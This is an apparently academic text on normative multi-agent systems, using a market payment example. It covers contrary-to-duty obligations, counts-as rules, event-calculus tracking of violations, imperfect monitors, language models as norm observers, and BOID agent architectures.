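| | Duty ends at the deadline | Duty persists without a new deadline | Duty persists and each late round counts |
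|---|---|---|---|
| Violations by round 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Effect of the 50 in round 5 | settles no duty | settles the debt | settles the debt and stops further violations |
| Total the buyer has to pay | 60 | 110 | 170 |

In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, a norm lapses once somebody has violated it or the deadline has passed. The buyer then keeps the goods for 60, and the seller gets nothing unless the operator passes the fine on. When the 50 arrives in round 5, the operator must decide whether to return it or count it towards the fine. Such a lapse would be strange for a debt but is natural for other duties. For example, if a bidder must confirm an offer before an auction closes, a confirmation two rounds later is useless.

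Most people would expect a debt to survive its due date. The buyer then owes both the 50 and the fine, and payment in round 5 settles the debt without removing the violation from the record. However, a surviving duty with no new deadline again cannot be violated, so a buyer who never pays has committed the same single violation as one who pays two rounds late. Counting each late round separately avoids this, since the buyer then commits a violation at *s*₃, another at *s*₄, and so on until it pays.

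The answer also affects how large the fine has to be. Comparing 60 with 50 assumed that the fine replaces the price. If the debt persists, even a small fine makes paying late more expensive than paying on time.

The tuple has no element for any of this, but a designer can add another norm, such as (payment overdue; O(paid); end of round 6; further fine), which applies only to buyers who have violated the original one. Philosophers call such a duty contrary-to-duty, and the obligation to pay a fine is another example. These duties are common in law and commerce, but deontic logicians have found them very difficult to handle.

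### Chisholm's puzzle

Standard deontic logic, the usual textbook system, adds an operator O to ordinary logic. O*p* means that it ought to be the case that *p*. It is true if *p* holds in every ideal world, where an ideal world is a possible situation in which everybody meets their obligations. The system includes two principles that matter here:

- If it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and it ought to be that *p*, then it ought to be that *q*.
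- It is never the case both that *p* ought to be and that ¬*p* ought to be. Logicians call this axiom D.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones who ought to go and help his neighbours. If Jones goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. Jones does not go. These four statements seem compatible, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The market contains a puzzle with the same structure. Let *p* mean that the buyer pays on time and *f* that the buyer pays a fine:

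1. It ought to be that the buyer pays on time: O*p*.
2. It ought to be that, if the buyer pays on time, it pays no fine: O(*p* → ¬*f*).
3. If the buyer does not pay on time, it ought to pay a fine: ¬*p* → O*f*.
4. The buyer does not pay on time: ¬*p*.

The first two statements imply that the buyer ought not to pay a fine, O¬*f*. The last two imply that it ought to pay one, O*f*. Axiom D rules out this combination, so an ordinary late payment has produced a contradiction.

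The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses several quick repairs, using the example of a broken promise and an apology. One is to drop axiom D, perhaps on the grounds that real moral dilemmas exist. But then the rest of the logic implies that a single dilemma makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

If statement 2 is instead written as *p* → O¬*f*, the contradiction disappears, but the new statement follows from the fact that the buyer did not pay, because in ordinary logic a conditional is true whenever its condition is false. If statement 3 is written as O(¬*p* → *f*), it follows from the duty to pay on time. It also no longer implies that a buyer who defaults ought to pay the fine, which was the purpose of statement 3.

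The version with *p* → O¬*f* still has an odd result. It contains O*p* and implies O*f*, which combine in standard deontic logic into O(*p* ∧ *f*), meaning that the buyer ought to pay on time and also pay a fine for not having done so. Writers on the paradox call this the pragmatic oddity.

The trouble arises because the logic has only one set of ideal worlds, and no buyer defaults in any of them. To decide what a defaulter should do, we have to rank the worlds in which the buyer has already defaulted. José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002) dealt with this by separating ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally the buyer pays on time and pays no fine, but once it can no longer avoid defaulting, its actual obligation is to pay the fine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should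 guide action. It suggests that the two obligations differ only in when they apply.

This works well for the market, because the duty to pay on time is in force until the end of round 3 and the duty to pay the fine begins afterwards. In other cases, both duties apply at the same time. Suppose that sellers must not list used goods, that any used goods they do list must carry the label "used", and that new goods must not carry it. If a seller lists a used camera, it ideally ought not to have the label, since the seller ought to list only new goods, but it ought to have the label because it is used.

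Rules that record violations explicitly can handle both cases. For the late payment, the operator's program needs two rules:

- If the deadline arrives and the buyer has not paid, record a violation.
- If there is a violation on record and no fine paid for it, the buyer has an obligation to pay 60 by the end of round 6.

If the buyer pays on time, the program records no violation, creates no duty to pay a fine, and does not need statement 2. If the buyer defaults, the program records that the buyer violated one obligation and now has another, and these two facts do not contradict each other. The program never combines them into a duty to pay on time and pay the fine, because it draws only the conclusions its rules specify. If the debt persists, the remaining duty is to pay the 50 late. The buyer can still do that, and it is sensible to require it together with the fine.

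The camera example needs two rules. One records a violation for any used item on the list, and the other records a further violation if the item has no label. A seller therefore has one violation for a labelled used camera and two for an unlabelled one. A labelled listing is better than an unlabelled one but still not acceptable, as we intended.

López y López and colleagues use the same idea in interlocking norms, where complying with or violating a primary norm triggers a secondary one. For example, if a student refuses to pay accommodation fees, a secondary norm specifies what the hall manager should do.

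Using a set of rules to avoid the paradox means giving up two guarantees of standard deontic logic, that obligations are consistent and that their implications can be derived. Dastani and colleagues recover some of the consistency by allowing two rules to have incompatible conclusions only if their conditions are also incompatible, so that no state can trigger both. Losing the implications may not matter much. In standard deontic logic, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, and an operator can do without such conclusions.

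### Norms on actions and norms on states

So far the content of the payment norm has been a state, namely that 50 has reached the seller. It could also have been an action, the buyer's transfer of 50. The two versions usually give the same result, but not always. If the buyer's parent company pays the seller in round 2, the buyer has fulfilled the norm on states without doing anything, but will violate the norm on actions at the end of round 3. If instead the buyer sends 50 in round 2 and the bank loses it, the buyer has complied with the norm on actions but violates the norm on states.

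Prohibitions can also concern either states or actions. In the train station example of Dastani and colleagues, being on the platform without a ticket is a violation, so the norm concerns a state. A norm on actions would instead forbid entering the platform without a ticket. A passenger who enters with a valid ticket and then drops it onto the tracks breaks the norm on states but not the norm on actions.

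The verdicts also differ in how long they last. The station's program recomputes the violations after every action, and it does not prevent a passenger from buying a ticket on the platform. If she buys one, the violation disappears, although the fine remains. Under a norm on actions, her violation is an event that occurred when she entered, and buying a ticket later does not undo it.

Shams and colleagues write their norms only in terms of actions. López y López and colleagues prefer goals, which are states to reach or avoid. They argue that goals can represent the other patterns, because agents act to change the state of their environment. Goals can do this only if the state contains enough information. The seller's balance is the same whether the buyer or the parent company paid the 50, so a norm about the balance cannot distinguish the two cases. The operator can add "the buyer has paid"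 to the state, but then has to decide which events count as payment by the buyer.

For a debt, a norm on states seems the better choice, since the seller wants the money and has little reason to care who sends it. The lost transfer is a harder case, because the buyer did its part and an operator who fines it is holding it responsible for the bank's mistake. But the buyer can guard against such a loss more easily than the seller can, by choosing a reliable bank or paying a round early. A norm on states gives it a reason to do so, whereas under a norm on actions the seller would bear the loss.

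## How a system tracks which norms apply and which are broken

An operator applying the payment norm has to start from a log of events. A typical entry might record a transfer of 50 from one account to another in round 2. The transfer could be a payment, a loan or a gift, so the operator's program needs a rule for deciding which it is before it can work out whether the buyer still owes anything.

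### What a transfer counts as

The philosopher John Searle separated brute facts from institutional facts, which exist only because of some set of rules. Artikis and Pitt illustrate the difference with property. Anyone can observe that a person is holding an object, but whether the person owns it is an institutional fact.

Institutions create such facts through counts-as rules, which have the form "in this institution, A counts as B". For example, a raised hand counts as a bid at an auction, and a letter with certain words in it counts as an offer. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalised these rules in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996).

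The market could have a counts-as rule that a transfer of 50 to the seller through the market's account, with the trade number attached, counts as the buyer's payment for that trade. The trade number identifies which of the buyer's debts the transfer settles.

*Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) describes INSTAL, a framework for specifying institutions with two kinds of rule. Generation rules connect an event with its meaning in the institution. In a market, for example, a transfer of money generates a payment. Consequence rules specify which facts begin or end as a result, so the payment ends the obligation to pay. If the market later accepts another currency, the operator can add one generation rule for the new kind of transfer and leave the consequence rules for payments unchanged.

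### Ability, power and permission

Many counts-as rules apply only to certain agents. The chair of a meeting can end it by banging the table with a wooden mallet, but a visitor can't. The chair has institutional power, which is the standing to create or change institutional facts by performing a particular act.

Artikis, Sergot and Pitt's *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* distinguishes power from both physical ability and permission. A visitor to a meeting can bang the table but lacks the power to close the meeting. A chair who has lost the connection to an online meeting still has the power to close it but no means of doing so.

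An agent can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. In the tutorial *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, Artikis and Pitt describe a committee vote in which the chair has the power to close the ballot as soon as it opens, but has permission to do so only after more than 10 units of time. If the chair closes it after 5, the ballot is closed and nobody else can vote, but the chair is liable to a sanction. The sanction leads to a penalty only if somebody objects, a feature the tutorial takes from Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings. The designer could instead have withheld the power for the first 10 units. An early attempt to close the ballot would then be void, and voting would continue.

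The difference affects who is recorded as breaking a norm. Suppose sellers in the market have the power to waive debts, but the operator forbids them to do so in return for good reviews. A seller makes such a deal in round 1. The waiver is forbidden but valid, so the buyer no longer owes the 50 and the seller has broken a norm. A program that treated forbidden acts as void would keep the debt on record and fine the buyer after round 3. The seller may deserve a sanction for buying a good review, but the buyer has not missed a payment.

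Powers and permissions can coincide in simple systems, and Artikis and colleagues designed their main example this way. It is a version of the contract-net protocol in which a cartographer invites explorers to bid for the task of mapping a region, awards the task to one of them and pays for the result. They used a program called the Causal Calculator to search for a state in which an agent had a power without the matching permission. With 3 explorers and 2 rounds of bidding, the longest possible run has 22 steps, and the program found no such state in any run. It also found no state in which an explorer had to report on a task without having won it. A designer can use such searches to catch mistakes before any agent joins, but each search covers only the numbers of agents and rounds that the designer tries.

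### Updating the normative state

The normative state is the record of which obligations, prohibitions and violations hold at a given moment. To keep it up to date, Artikis and colleagues use the event calculus, a formalism for reasoning about events and their effects that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Facts that can change over time are called fluents. An event may initiate a fluent, which means that the fluent starts to hold, or terminate it. The main principle is that a fluent *F* holds at time *T* if

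- some event initiated *F* at an earlier time *T*′, and
- no event terminated *F* at any time from *T*′ up to, but not including, *T*.

The buyer's obligation to pay 50 persists until some event ends it, so the program does not need to confirm it in every round.

For the market, let round *i* run from time *i* to time *i* + 1, so that round 3 ends at time 4. The goods arrive at time 0. The operator could then use these rules for each trade:

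1. A courier's scan at the buyer's address counts as delivery.
2. A transfer of 50 to the seller through the market's account, with the trade number, counts as payment.
3. Delivery initiates the obligation to pay 50.
4. Payment terminates that obligation.
5. If the obligation holds when round 3 ends, the end of the round terminates it, initiates a violation and initiates an obligation to pay the fine of 60.

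Suppose the buyer pays in round 2. The program processes the log as follows:

| Time | Event in the log | What it counts as | Normative state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | courier scans the crate | delivery | buyer must pay 50 |
| 2 | 50 reaches the seller through the account | payment | no obligation |
| 4 | clock reaches the end of round 3 | deadline | no obligation, no violation |

If the buyer pays nothing until time 5, the obligation still holds at time 4. Rule 5 then records a violation, imposes a fine and terminates the obligation. When the buyer pays 50 at time 5, rule 4 has no obligation left to terminate. An operator who wants the duty to pay the price to continue after the deadline can delete the words "terminates it" from rule 5.

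Rule 5 can check an obligation at the end of the round, even though the end of the round also terminates it, because a fluent still holds at the moment an event terminates it. A fluent starts to hold only after the moment an event initiates it. Artikis and colleagues rely on this timing in their contract-net example. One explorer wins a task but has not reported the result when the deadline passes at time 10. The obligation to report still holds at time 10, so the deadline triggers a sanction, which appears in the record from time 11.

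Under the same convention, the program records a violation when an honest buyer's transfer arrives exactly at the deadline, with a timestamp of 4, because the obligation still holds at that time. The operator can prevent this by giving all transfers in round 3 a timestamp before 4. A buyer who pays before delivery has a worse problem. Rule 4 does nothing because there is no obligation yet, and delivery then creates a debt that the buyer has already paid. Rule 3 therefore needs the extra condition that no payment for this trade is on record. Both mistakes are easy to correct, but also easy to overlook when reading the rules. If the specification is written as an executable program, the designer can test it on invented logs first.

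A monitor that only has to detect violations can be much simpler. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives an algorithm that goes through a run once and stores a single yes-or-no value for whether the norm is in force, so its memory does not grow with the length of the run. However, a single value cannot track several debts separately. If a buyer takes three deliveries and pays for one, the payment resets the value and the algorithm treats the norm as obeyed. To track each debt, the operator would have to write a separate copy of the norm for each trade.

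### Electronic institutions and the fish market

The rules above work on a log that the program receives after the event. In an electronic institution, software also stands between the agents and handles their messages as they send them. Noriega, Esteva and their colleagues developed the idea from a fish-market auction, in which the auctioneer calls out falling prices for a crate of fish and the first buyer to respond gets it.

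Every agent in the institution has a role, such as buyer, seller or auctioneer, which determines what kinds of message it can send. A shared "dialogic framework" fixes the format and vocabulary of these messages, so that a program from one firm can understand a bid from another. Agents exchange messages within scenes, which Artikis and Pitt describe as essentially finite state diagrams with a message on each transition. In the auction scene, a call from the auctioneer leads to a state in which buyers may bid, and a bid leads to a state in which the crate is sold. Other scenes might cover admitting buyers or settling their accounts. The institution also has conditions for moving between scenes, which can depend on an agent's role and the messages it has sent.

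Normative rules, such as the winning buyer's duty to pay, add obligations and prohibitions about messages. In the syntax used in the survey by Artikis and Pitt, a rule obliges an agent to send one message before another if some condition holds. A permission can cover an interval; for example, a voter may be permitted to vote between the chair's call for votes and the close of the ballot.

A designer can draw all this in a graphical editor called ISLANDER, and a platform called AMELI then runs the institution. AMELI supports the agents' communication and enforces the rules. If a buyer's program sends a bid, AMELI can check the sender's role and the current state of the scene. A bid for a crate that somebody else has just bought matches no transition from that state, so AMELI doesn't let it through. The early version that blocked forbidden actions used similar devices, called "interagents".

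Tracking is easy in this setting because the events that matter are messages. A bid is just a message sent in the right scene, so software that handles every message can keep a complete record of the bidding. According to Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, agents can never violate the norms of an ISLANDER institution running on AMELI; that is, AMELI relies entirely on regimentation.

But blocking messages cannot make the winning buyer send a payment. At most, the software could keep the buyer out of later scenes until the payment arrives, but this helps little if the buyer has already left with the fish. Artikis and Pitt add that such rigid systems may discourage agents from joining, and that the blocking devices may themselves be faulty.

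Other platforms let agents break norms. The interpreter of 2OPL, a language for programming organisations, repeatedly observes the agents' messages and actions, works out their effects on the shared environment, and then applies the norms and any sanctions. It can respond only to actions it observes.

### A payment in cash

Suppose the buyer hands the seller 50 in cash in round 2. The money does not pass through the market's account, so the payment is missing from the log. At time 4, the program records a violation and charges the fine. If the norm only requires that 50 reach the seller, the buyer has not broken it, but has to pay 110 for goods that cost 50.

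The mistake occurs because the event calculus program concludes that the obligation still holds when it finds no event that terminated it. Logic programmers call this negation as failure, which means that a program treats a statement as false if it cannot derive it. The method is reasonable if the log contains every relevant event, but if the log omits cash payments, the lack of a recorded payment doesn't show that the buyer has not paid.

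Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout observed in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) that earlier work had mainly assumed perfect monitoring. They proposed several types of monitor and a logical analysis of them. In 2014, Alechina, Dastani and Logan defined more exactly what a monitor with limited observations can establish.

In their theory, a monitor has a finite set Φ of yes-or-no queries that it can ask about a state. Two states are indistinguishable if they give the same answers to all the queries in Φ. With *k* queries, the monitor can therefore distinguish at most 2ᵏ types of state. Two runs are indistinguishable if the first state of one is indistinguishable from the first state of the other, and likewise for the second states and so on. The monitor's verdict on whether a run violates a norm is

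- true, if all the runs indistinguishable from it (including the run itself) violate the norm,
- false, if none of them does, and
- undefined, if some do and others don't.

A monitor is perfect for a norm if its verdict is never undefined.

Suppose the market's monitor can check only whether the courier has scanned the goods, whether 50 has arrived through the account, and whether round 3 has ended. If the money arrives through the account in round 2, every run with the same observations contains a payment in round 2, so the verdict on violation is "false". A run with a cash payment produces the same observations as a run with no payment, but only the run with no payment violates the norm. The correct verdict on both is therefore "undefined". The operator's program fined the buyer even though its observations could not establish a violation.

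In the paper's example, a car must not exceed 60 mph on a stretch of ring road, and its speed is always 60, 70 or 80. A camera can detect speeds above 70 but cannot distinguish 60 from 70. The monitor's verdict that the car broke the limit is therefore true at 80 and undefined at 60 or 70. Records from this camera can prove that a driver broke the limit but not that a driver kept to it. The account records have the opposite limitation, since they can prove payment but not default.

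These verdicts depend on which runs are possible. In a market where all the participants are programs that can pay only through the account, no run contains a cash payment, and the same monitor is perfect. A designer using the theory must therefore know what could happen that the monitor cannot observe, which is hard in an open system. The theory also assumes that each query gets a true answer. It can still represent a seller who ships a crate of stones if the query is "did the courier scan a crate?" rather than "did the oranges arrive?". The answer to the first query is yes whether the crate holds stones or oranges, so the monitor cannot detect whether the seller has delivered.

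### Better monitors and approximate norms

An operator that cannot see cash payments could send a courier to witness them or accept a report from the seller, though the seller may have a reason to lie. The operator can also sometimes infer a payment from later events. For example, if only buyers who have paid can activate the seller's guarantee, and the buyer activates it in round 3, the buyer must have paid.

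More observation usually costs more. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi treat the placement of monitors as an optimisation problem. They start with a set of possible monitors, each of which can determine part of the state at some cost, and a set of norms with penalties for violations. They look for the combination that gives the system the highest utility within a budget, and evaluate several heuristics for approximating it. Suppose that in the market a courier who witnesses payments costs 2 per trade, and that one trade in a hundred would otherwise lead to a wrongful fine of 60. The courier then costs 200 for every 60 in wrongful fines prevented. Refunding the buyer would be cheaper, if the operator could find out afterwards what had happened.

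Alechina, Dastani and Logan suggest changing the norm instead. Given an ideal norm and a monitor, their procedure constructs an approximate norm that the monitor can check perfectly. The approximation is optimal in the sense that any other would leave at least as many violations of the ideal norm undetected. (This measure makes sense only with some limit on false alarms. A norm that every possible run violates would leave nothing undetected, since it would condemn everybody.)

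For the camera, an approximate norm could set the speed limit at 80. Everyone who breaks it has also broken the limit of 60, so no innocent driver is fined, but drivers at 70 go unpunished. On a long motorway, the designer may also have to choose between approximations. With a few accurate cameras, the norm becomes a ban on speeding near a camera. Many cheap, inaccurate cameras can cover more of the road, but the designer then has to adjust the speed limit they enforce.

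The market has no useful approximation of this kind. To the monitor, every run without a transfer looks the same as a run with a cash payment, so any checkable norm that catches defaulting buyers also catches some who have paid in cash. The operator has to require something slightly different, that 50 arrive *through the market's account* by the end of round 3, which the monitor can check perfectly. Because the counts-as rule for payment recognises only account transfers, it both interprets the log and replaces a norm that the operator cannot check with one that it can.

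Whether this is fair depends mostly on what the buyer knew. A buyer who read the rule before trading could easily have used the account, so a fine for paying in cash punishes the breach of a real, if bureaucratic, norm. If the rules only mentioned paying the seller 50, the buyer has a good complaint. Alechina, Dastani and Logan similarly argue that agents need to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply. The operator also may not be free to make the change, for example if the norm comes from a statute or a contract the parties have already signed.

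Publishing an approximate norm also has a drawback, because agents can adapt to it. The paper mentions a university that requires lecturers to return feedback to students by a deadline. Software can't easily judge the quality of the feedback, but it can check for a grade and a minimum amount of text on each part of the assignment. A lecturer who knows this could paste the same paragraph into every message. The approximation would then detect fewer violations of the ideal norm than it did when lecturers didn't know about it. The theory compares norms on a fixed set of possible runs, so it doesn't predict which runs will become more common once agents know what the monitor checks.

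### Multimodal models as monitors

Queries such as "is this proper feedback?" or "are these oranges?" are hard to answer with hand-written code. Multimodal language models, which take both text and images as input, may be able to answer them. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, March 2026) tests how well five such models recognise norms and violations.

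Chowdhury and colleagues chose five everyday norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering in a park, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. They had GPT-4o write six short stories for each norm. In two, the main character complies and is either praised or not. In three, the character violates the norm and receives no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, a bystander scolds both the violator and those who watched without objecting. They call the rule that one should punish violators a metanorm. GPT-4o also turned each story into a four-panel comic strip, which gave 30 texts and 30 strips.

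Each model answered eight questions about every story, giving 240 answers for the texts and 240 for the strips. The first two questions asked what the norm was and to whom it applied. The others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a violation at the beginning and whether anybody scolded the violator. Two members of the team agreed on the correct answers. Outsiders checked 12 of the texts and their strips, and matched these answers in 96 to 100% of cases.

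| Model | Correct on texts | Correct on comic strips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| LLaMa-4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five models | 95.3% | 83.6% |

GPT-4o made 3 mistakes on the texts and 18 on the strips. It might have had an advantage because it had produced both, so Chowdhury and colleagues had another image generator, Seedream 4.0, redraw the littering stories, and GPT-4o still did best.

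Accuracy also varied with the type of story. Across texts and strips, the median was 95.8% for stories with an ordinary violation, 90.6% for stories with compliance and only 75% for the metanorm stories. To answer correctly about a metanorm, a model has to work out who broke the original norm, who punished the violation and who failed to. Operators who expect participants to punish one another should therefore be cautious about using a model to check that they do.

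The results on comic strips are more worrying for an ordinary monitor. The questions the models struggled with included whether the character had complied and whether there had been a violation at the beginning, the two things a monitor most needs to determine. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect the models had difficulty following the order of the panels or misunderstood the questions.

An accuracy of 95% may also sound better than it is. Suppose buyers default in 100 out of 2,000 trades, and a model correctly judges 95% of the defaults and 95% of the payments. It detects 95 defaults but also reports 95 of the 1,900 payments as defaults, so half of its reports are false. At 84%, close to the average for the strips, it detects 84 defaults and makes 304 false reports. These figures are only an illustration, because the scores in the study cover all eight questions, and four of every six stories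 contained a violation. In a market where most buyers pay, violations are rarer than in those stories, so a larger share of the reports are false.

The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But the stories were easy in some respects. They were about a hundred words long, contained well-known norms and had no deadlines to calculate, and nobody in them was trying to deceive the monitor. A seller who knows that a model will inspect a photograph of the crate can put a layer of oranges on top of the stones, or reuse a photograph from last week.

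It seems sensible to give a model a limited part of the job. *A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems* proposes an architecture in which separate observers report to monitors, which compare the reports with a representation of each norm. In the market, a model could be an observer that examines a photograph and reports whether the crate contains oranges. The event calculus rules would then create the debt, count the rounds and record any violation. The operator can inspect those rules, and the same log always produces the same result, so a buyer who disputes a fine can at least find out which reported event led to it.

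The model's report would serve as an answer to one of the monitor's queries, but the theory of imperfect monitors assumes that such answers are correct. If the model mistakes lemons for oranges, even a monitor that the theory counts as perfect will give a wrong verdict. An operator could have a person check each report before it leads to a fine. In the example with 2,000 trades, that person would review 190 accusations rather than every trade. The 5 defaults that the model missed would still go unpunished.

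## How norms differ from an agent's own plans and enter into them

The operator's records can show that the buyer owes 50, but not whether it will pay. That depends on the buyer's own plans, which the operator can neither see nor change.

### Plans and intentions

A plan is a course of action that an agent has adopted to reach its own goals and may drop. Much of the work on software agents takes its idea of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. The buyer may want to pay in round 1 to improve its reputation, and believe that it can, but still be undecided. Once it intends to pay, it treats the matter as settled. It works out how to do it, such as by moving money into the market's account, and rejects any purchase that would use up the 50. It can still reconsider, but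 an agent that constantly reconsidered everything would get very little done.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs with a component for each of these three attitudes. According to *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001), two reasons for including intentions are that they make an agent's behaviour more stable and allow for its limited capacity to reason.

2APL is a programming language for such agents. Its programmers write rules that link a goal and a condition on the agent's beliefs to a plan, as Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues explain in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*. For example, a buyer that has the goal of paying and believes it has money in the bank might adopt the plan "log in, then transfer 50". If the first step fails because the bank's site is down, a repair rule can substitute a different plan.

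### A plan to pay and a duty to pay

Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008), in *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, observe that norms reduce the computation an agent needs to make a decision. An agent's own plan can do the same, since a robot that has firmly decided to keep right saves as much computation as one that obeys a rule to keep right. The difference matters mainly to the other robots, which can't rely on a decision that they don't know about and that the first robot may reverse.

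In the market, suppose that the buyer plans to pay in round 1, while the rules require payment by the end of round 3.

| | Plan to pay in round 1 | Duty to pay by the end of round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts it | the buyer | the operator, for everyone who trades |
| Who may drop it | the buyer, at any time | the seller by waiving the debt, or the operator by repealing the rule |
| Is it public? | not unless the buyer announces it | yes |
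| Whom it binds | the buyer, until it changes its mind | any agent in the role of buyer |
| Does it survive the agent's replacement? | only if the new agent adopts it too | yes |

If the buyer finds a better use for its money in round 1 and decides to pay in round 3 instead, it wrongs nobody, because the seller had no claim to the money in round 1. If the buyer then decides not to pay at all, it has dropped another plan, but changing its mind does not cancel the debt.

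Announcing a plan does not turn it into a norm. If the buyer mentions that it expects to pay in round 1, the seller learns something useful but has no claim to early payment. But if the buyer *promises* to pay in round 1, and the market's rules recognise such promises, the seller acquires a claim and the buyer can no longer drop the plan on its own.

Owners often replace software agents. If the buyer's owner installs a new version in round 2, the old version's plans disappear unless the owner copies them over, and the new version may have better ones. The debt is still in the market's records, and the owner is still responsible for it. The new version therefore has to find out about an obligation that arose before it existed.

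### From a norm to a plan

For the payment rule to affect what the buyer does, the buyer has to learn of the rule, judge whether it applies, weigh it against its own goals and the sanction, and choose a plan that obeys or breaks it. In the system that Dybalova and colleagues built, the first two steps are easy because the agent receives a notification of its obligation, the deadline and the sanction when a norm's condition becomes true.

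An agent in an open system may have to be more suspicious. Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum, in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1999), distinguish recognising a norm from accepting it. Suppose the buyer receives a message that all buyers must now pay a surcharge of 10 to the seller. Before treating this as a norm, the buyer should check whether the sender has authority over prices, whether the message applies to buyers like itself, and whether the sender is acting for the market or only for its own profit. If the message passes these tests, the buyer believes the norm exists but does not yet have the goal of paying the surcharge. Conte and colleagues hold that an autonomous agent accepts a norm only if it sees doing so as a way to achieve one of its own goals. Even then it may not comply, because another goal may matter more.

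Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, objects to accounts in which norms only prune an agent's possible actions. Norms are also meant to give agents new goals. The payment rule fits this view, since a buyer that already has the goods has no reason of its own to pay 50. A designer could implement the ban on selling other people's goods by removing options from the seller's list, but a duty to pay requires the buyer to make a plan it would not otherwise have considered.

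### Agents that always obey

The simplest design leaves out the weighing. Shams and colleagues give the example of NoA, an architecture whose agents choose from existing plans and always comply with the norms. They can always comply because they have no goals or values of their own that might conflict with the norms. A buyer of this kind would discard every plan that misses the deadline and carry out one of the others.

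An agent that always obeys norms takes little computation to run and is easy to predict. It would suit an owner who wants to avoid ever having to explain a violation to a court. But it also obeys when the norm fits the case badly. For example, an obedient buyer pays 50 for an invalid licence key unless the norm makes an exception. Shams and colleagues argue that an agent is sometimes better off breaking a norm if obeying it would prevent the agent from achieving an important goal or complying with a more important norm.

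An operator who wrote all the agents could choose between the two designs, but in an open market each agent's owner chooses, so the operator has to expect both kinds.

### BOID and its types of agent

BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions, desires) adds obligations to the three attitudes of the BDI model. Each of the four is a component containing rules of the form "if *a*, then *w*", and the components can conflict. In *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (2002), Dastani and van der Torre classify agents by how they resolve these conflicts.

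In the basic version, each component has a fixed priority. The agent works out what to do as follows:

1. It starts with a set that contains only its observations.
2. It finds the rules that apply. A rule applies if its condition is in the set and its conclusion does not contradict anything there.
3. It takes the applicable rule with the highest priority and adds the conclusion to the set.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no rule can add anything new, and then passes the set to a planner.

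In *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) classify agents by which of these four components override which others. Of the 24 possible orders, they consider only the six that put beliefs first, which they call realistic. An agent that put desires before beliefs could conclude that it is going on holiday even though it knows it can't get time off work. They call an agent stable if its intentions override its desires and obligations, and unstable if the reverse holds. An agent is social if its obligations override its desires, and selfish if its desires override its obligations.

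Suppose the buyer has received the oranges and has 50 left. It ought to pay the seller, it already intends to buy a batch of lemons for 50, and it would like to spend 50 on advertising. It believes it can afford only one of these. An agent of type BIOD, which is stable and social, starts with a set containing the observation that the oranges have arrived. None of its beliefs adds anything yet, so it applies the intention and adds "buy lemons". Its beliefs then add "don't pay the seller" and "don't advertise". The conclusion of the rule for the obligation now contradicts the set, so the rule no longer applies and the buyer defaults.

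| Type | With the plan to buy lemons | Without any earlier plan |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | buys lemons | pays the seller |
| BIDO | buys lemons | advertises |
| BOID, BODI | pays the seller | pays the seller |
| BDIO, BDOI | advertises | advertises |

Broersen and colleagues accept that a "social" agent breaks the norm here. They remark that even social agents can violate an obligation if they earlier intended to do something else and are not open-minded enough to reconsider. In one of their examples, a person who intends to go to the cinema but has a duty to visit their mother goes to the cinema, unless they reconsider. The stability that makes intentions useful to the agent can therefore be bad for everyone who relies on the norm.

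Sometimes the agent must also consider what follows from a choice before making it. Broersen and colleagues discuss Al, who owes Bob a favour but has an incompatible duty to Chris. If Al lets Bob down, he ought to tell him. The favour may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob would give Al a reputation for being unreliable. Al should consider the duty to tell Bob when deciding whom to help, even though it arises only once he has decided against Bob. A buyer thinking of defaulting could likewise consider the duty to pay the fine. The full version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to select a set, including at random, and admit that all have drawbacks.

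Fixed priorities make the agent's reasoning easy to follow, but they don't depend on amounts. A buyer of type BIOD that intends to buy lemons will default whether the fine is 60 or 6,000. The designer could add a desire to avoid fines, but it would still rank below the intention, however large the fine. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) later revised the architecture to make explicit how an agent adopts future goals, prioritises them and forms intentions.

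### Choosing a plan by its value

Shams and colleagues use numbers instead. Their agent has several goals with values and several norms with penalties. It generates all the possible plans, where a plan is a feasible sequence of actions that achieves at least one goal. The value of a plan π is then

U(π) = (total value of the goals π achieves) − (total penalty for the norms π breaks),

and the agent chooses a plan for which U(π) is highest.

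In their earthquake example, running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. Building a shelter too soon after detecting shocks costs 5, and failing to stop the water supply after detecting poison costs 10. Their program finds three plans:

- The agent runs the hospital only, for a value of 25.
- It runs the hospital and organises the camp, but breaks the ban on building twice, for a value of 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33.
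- It does both without breaking any norm, for a value of 43.

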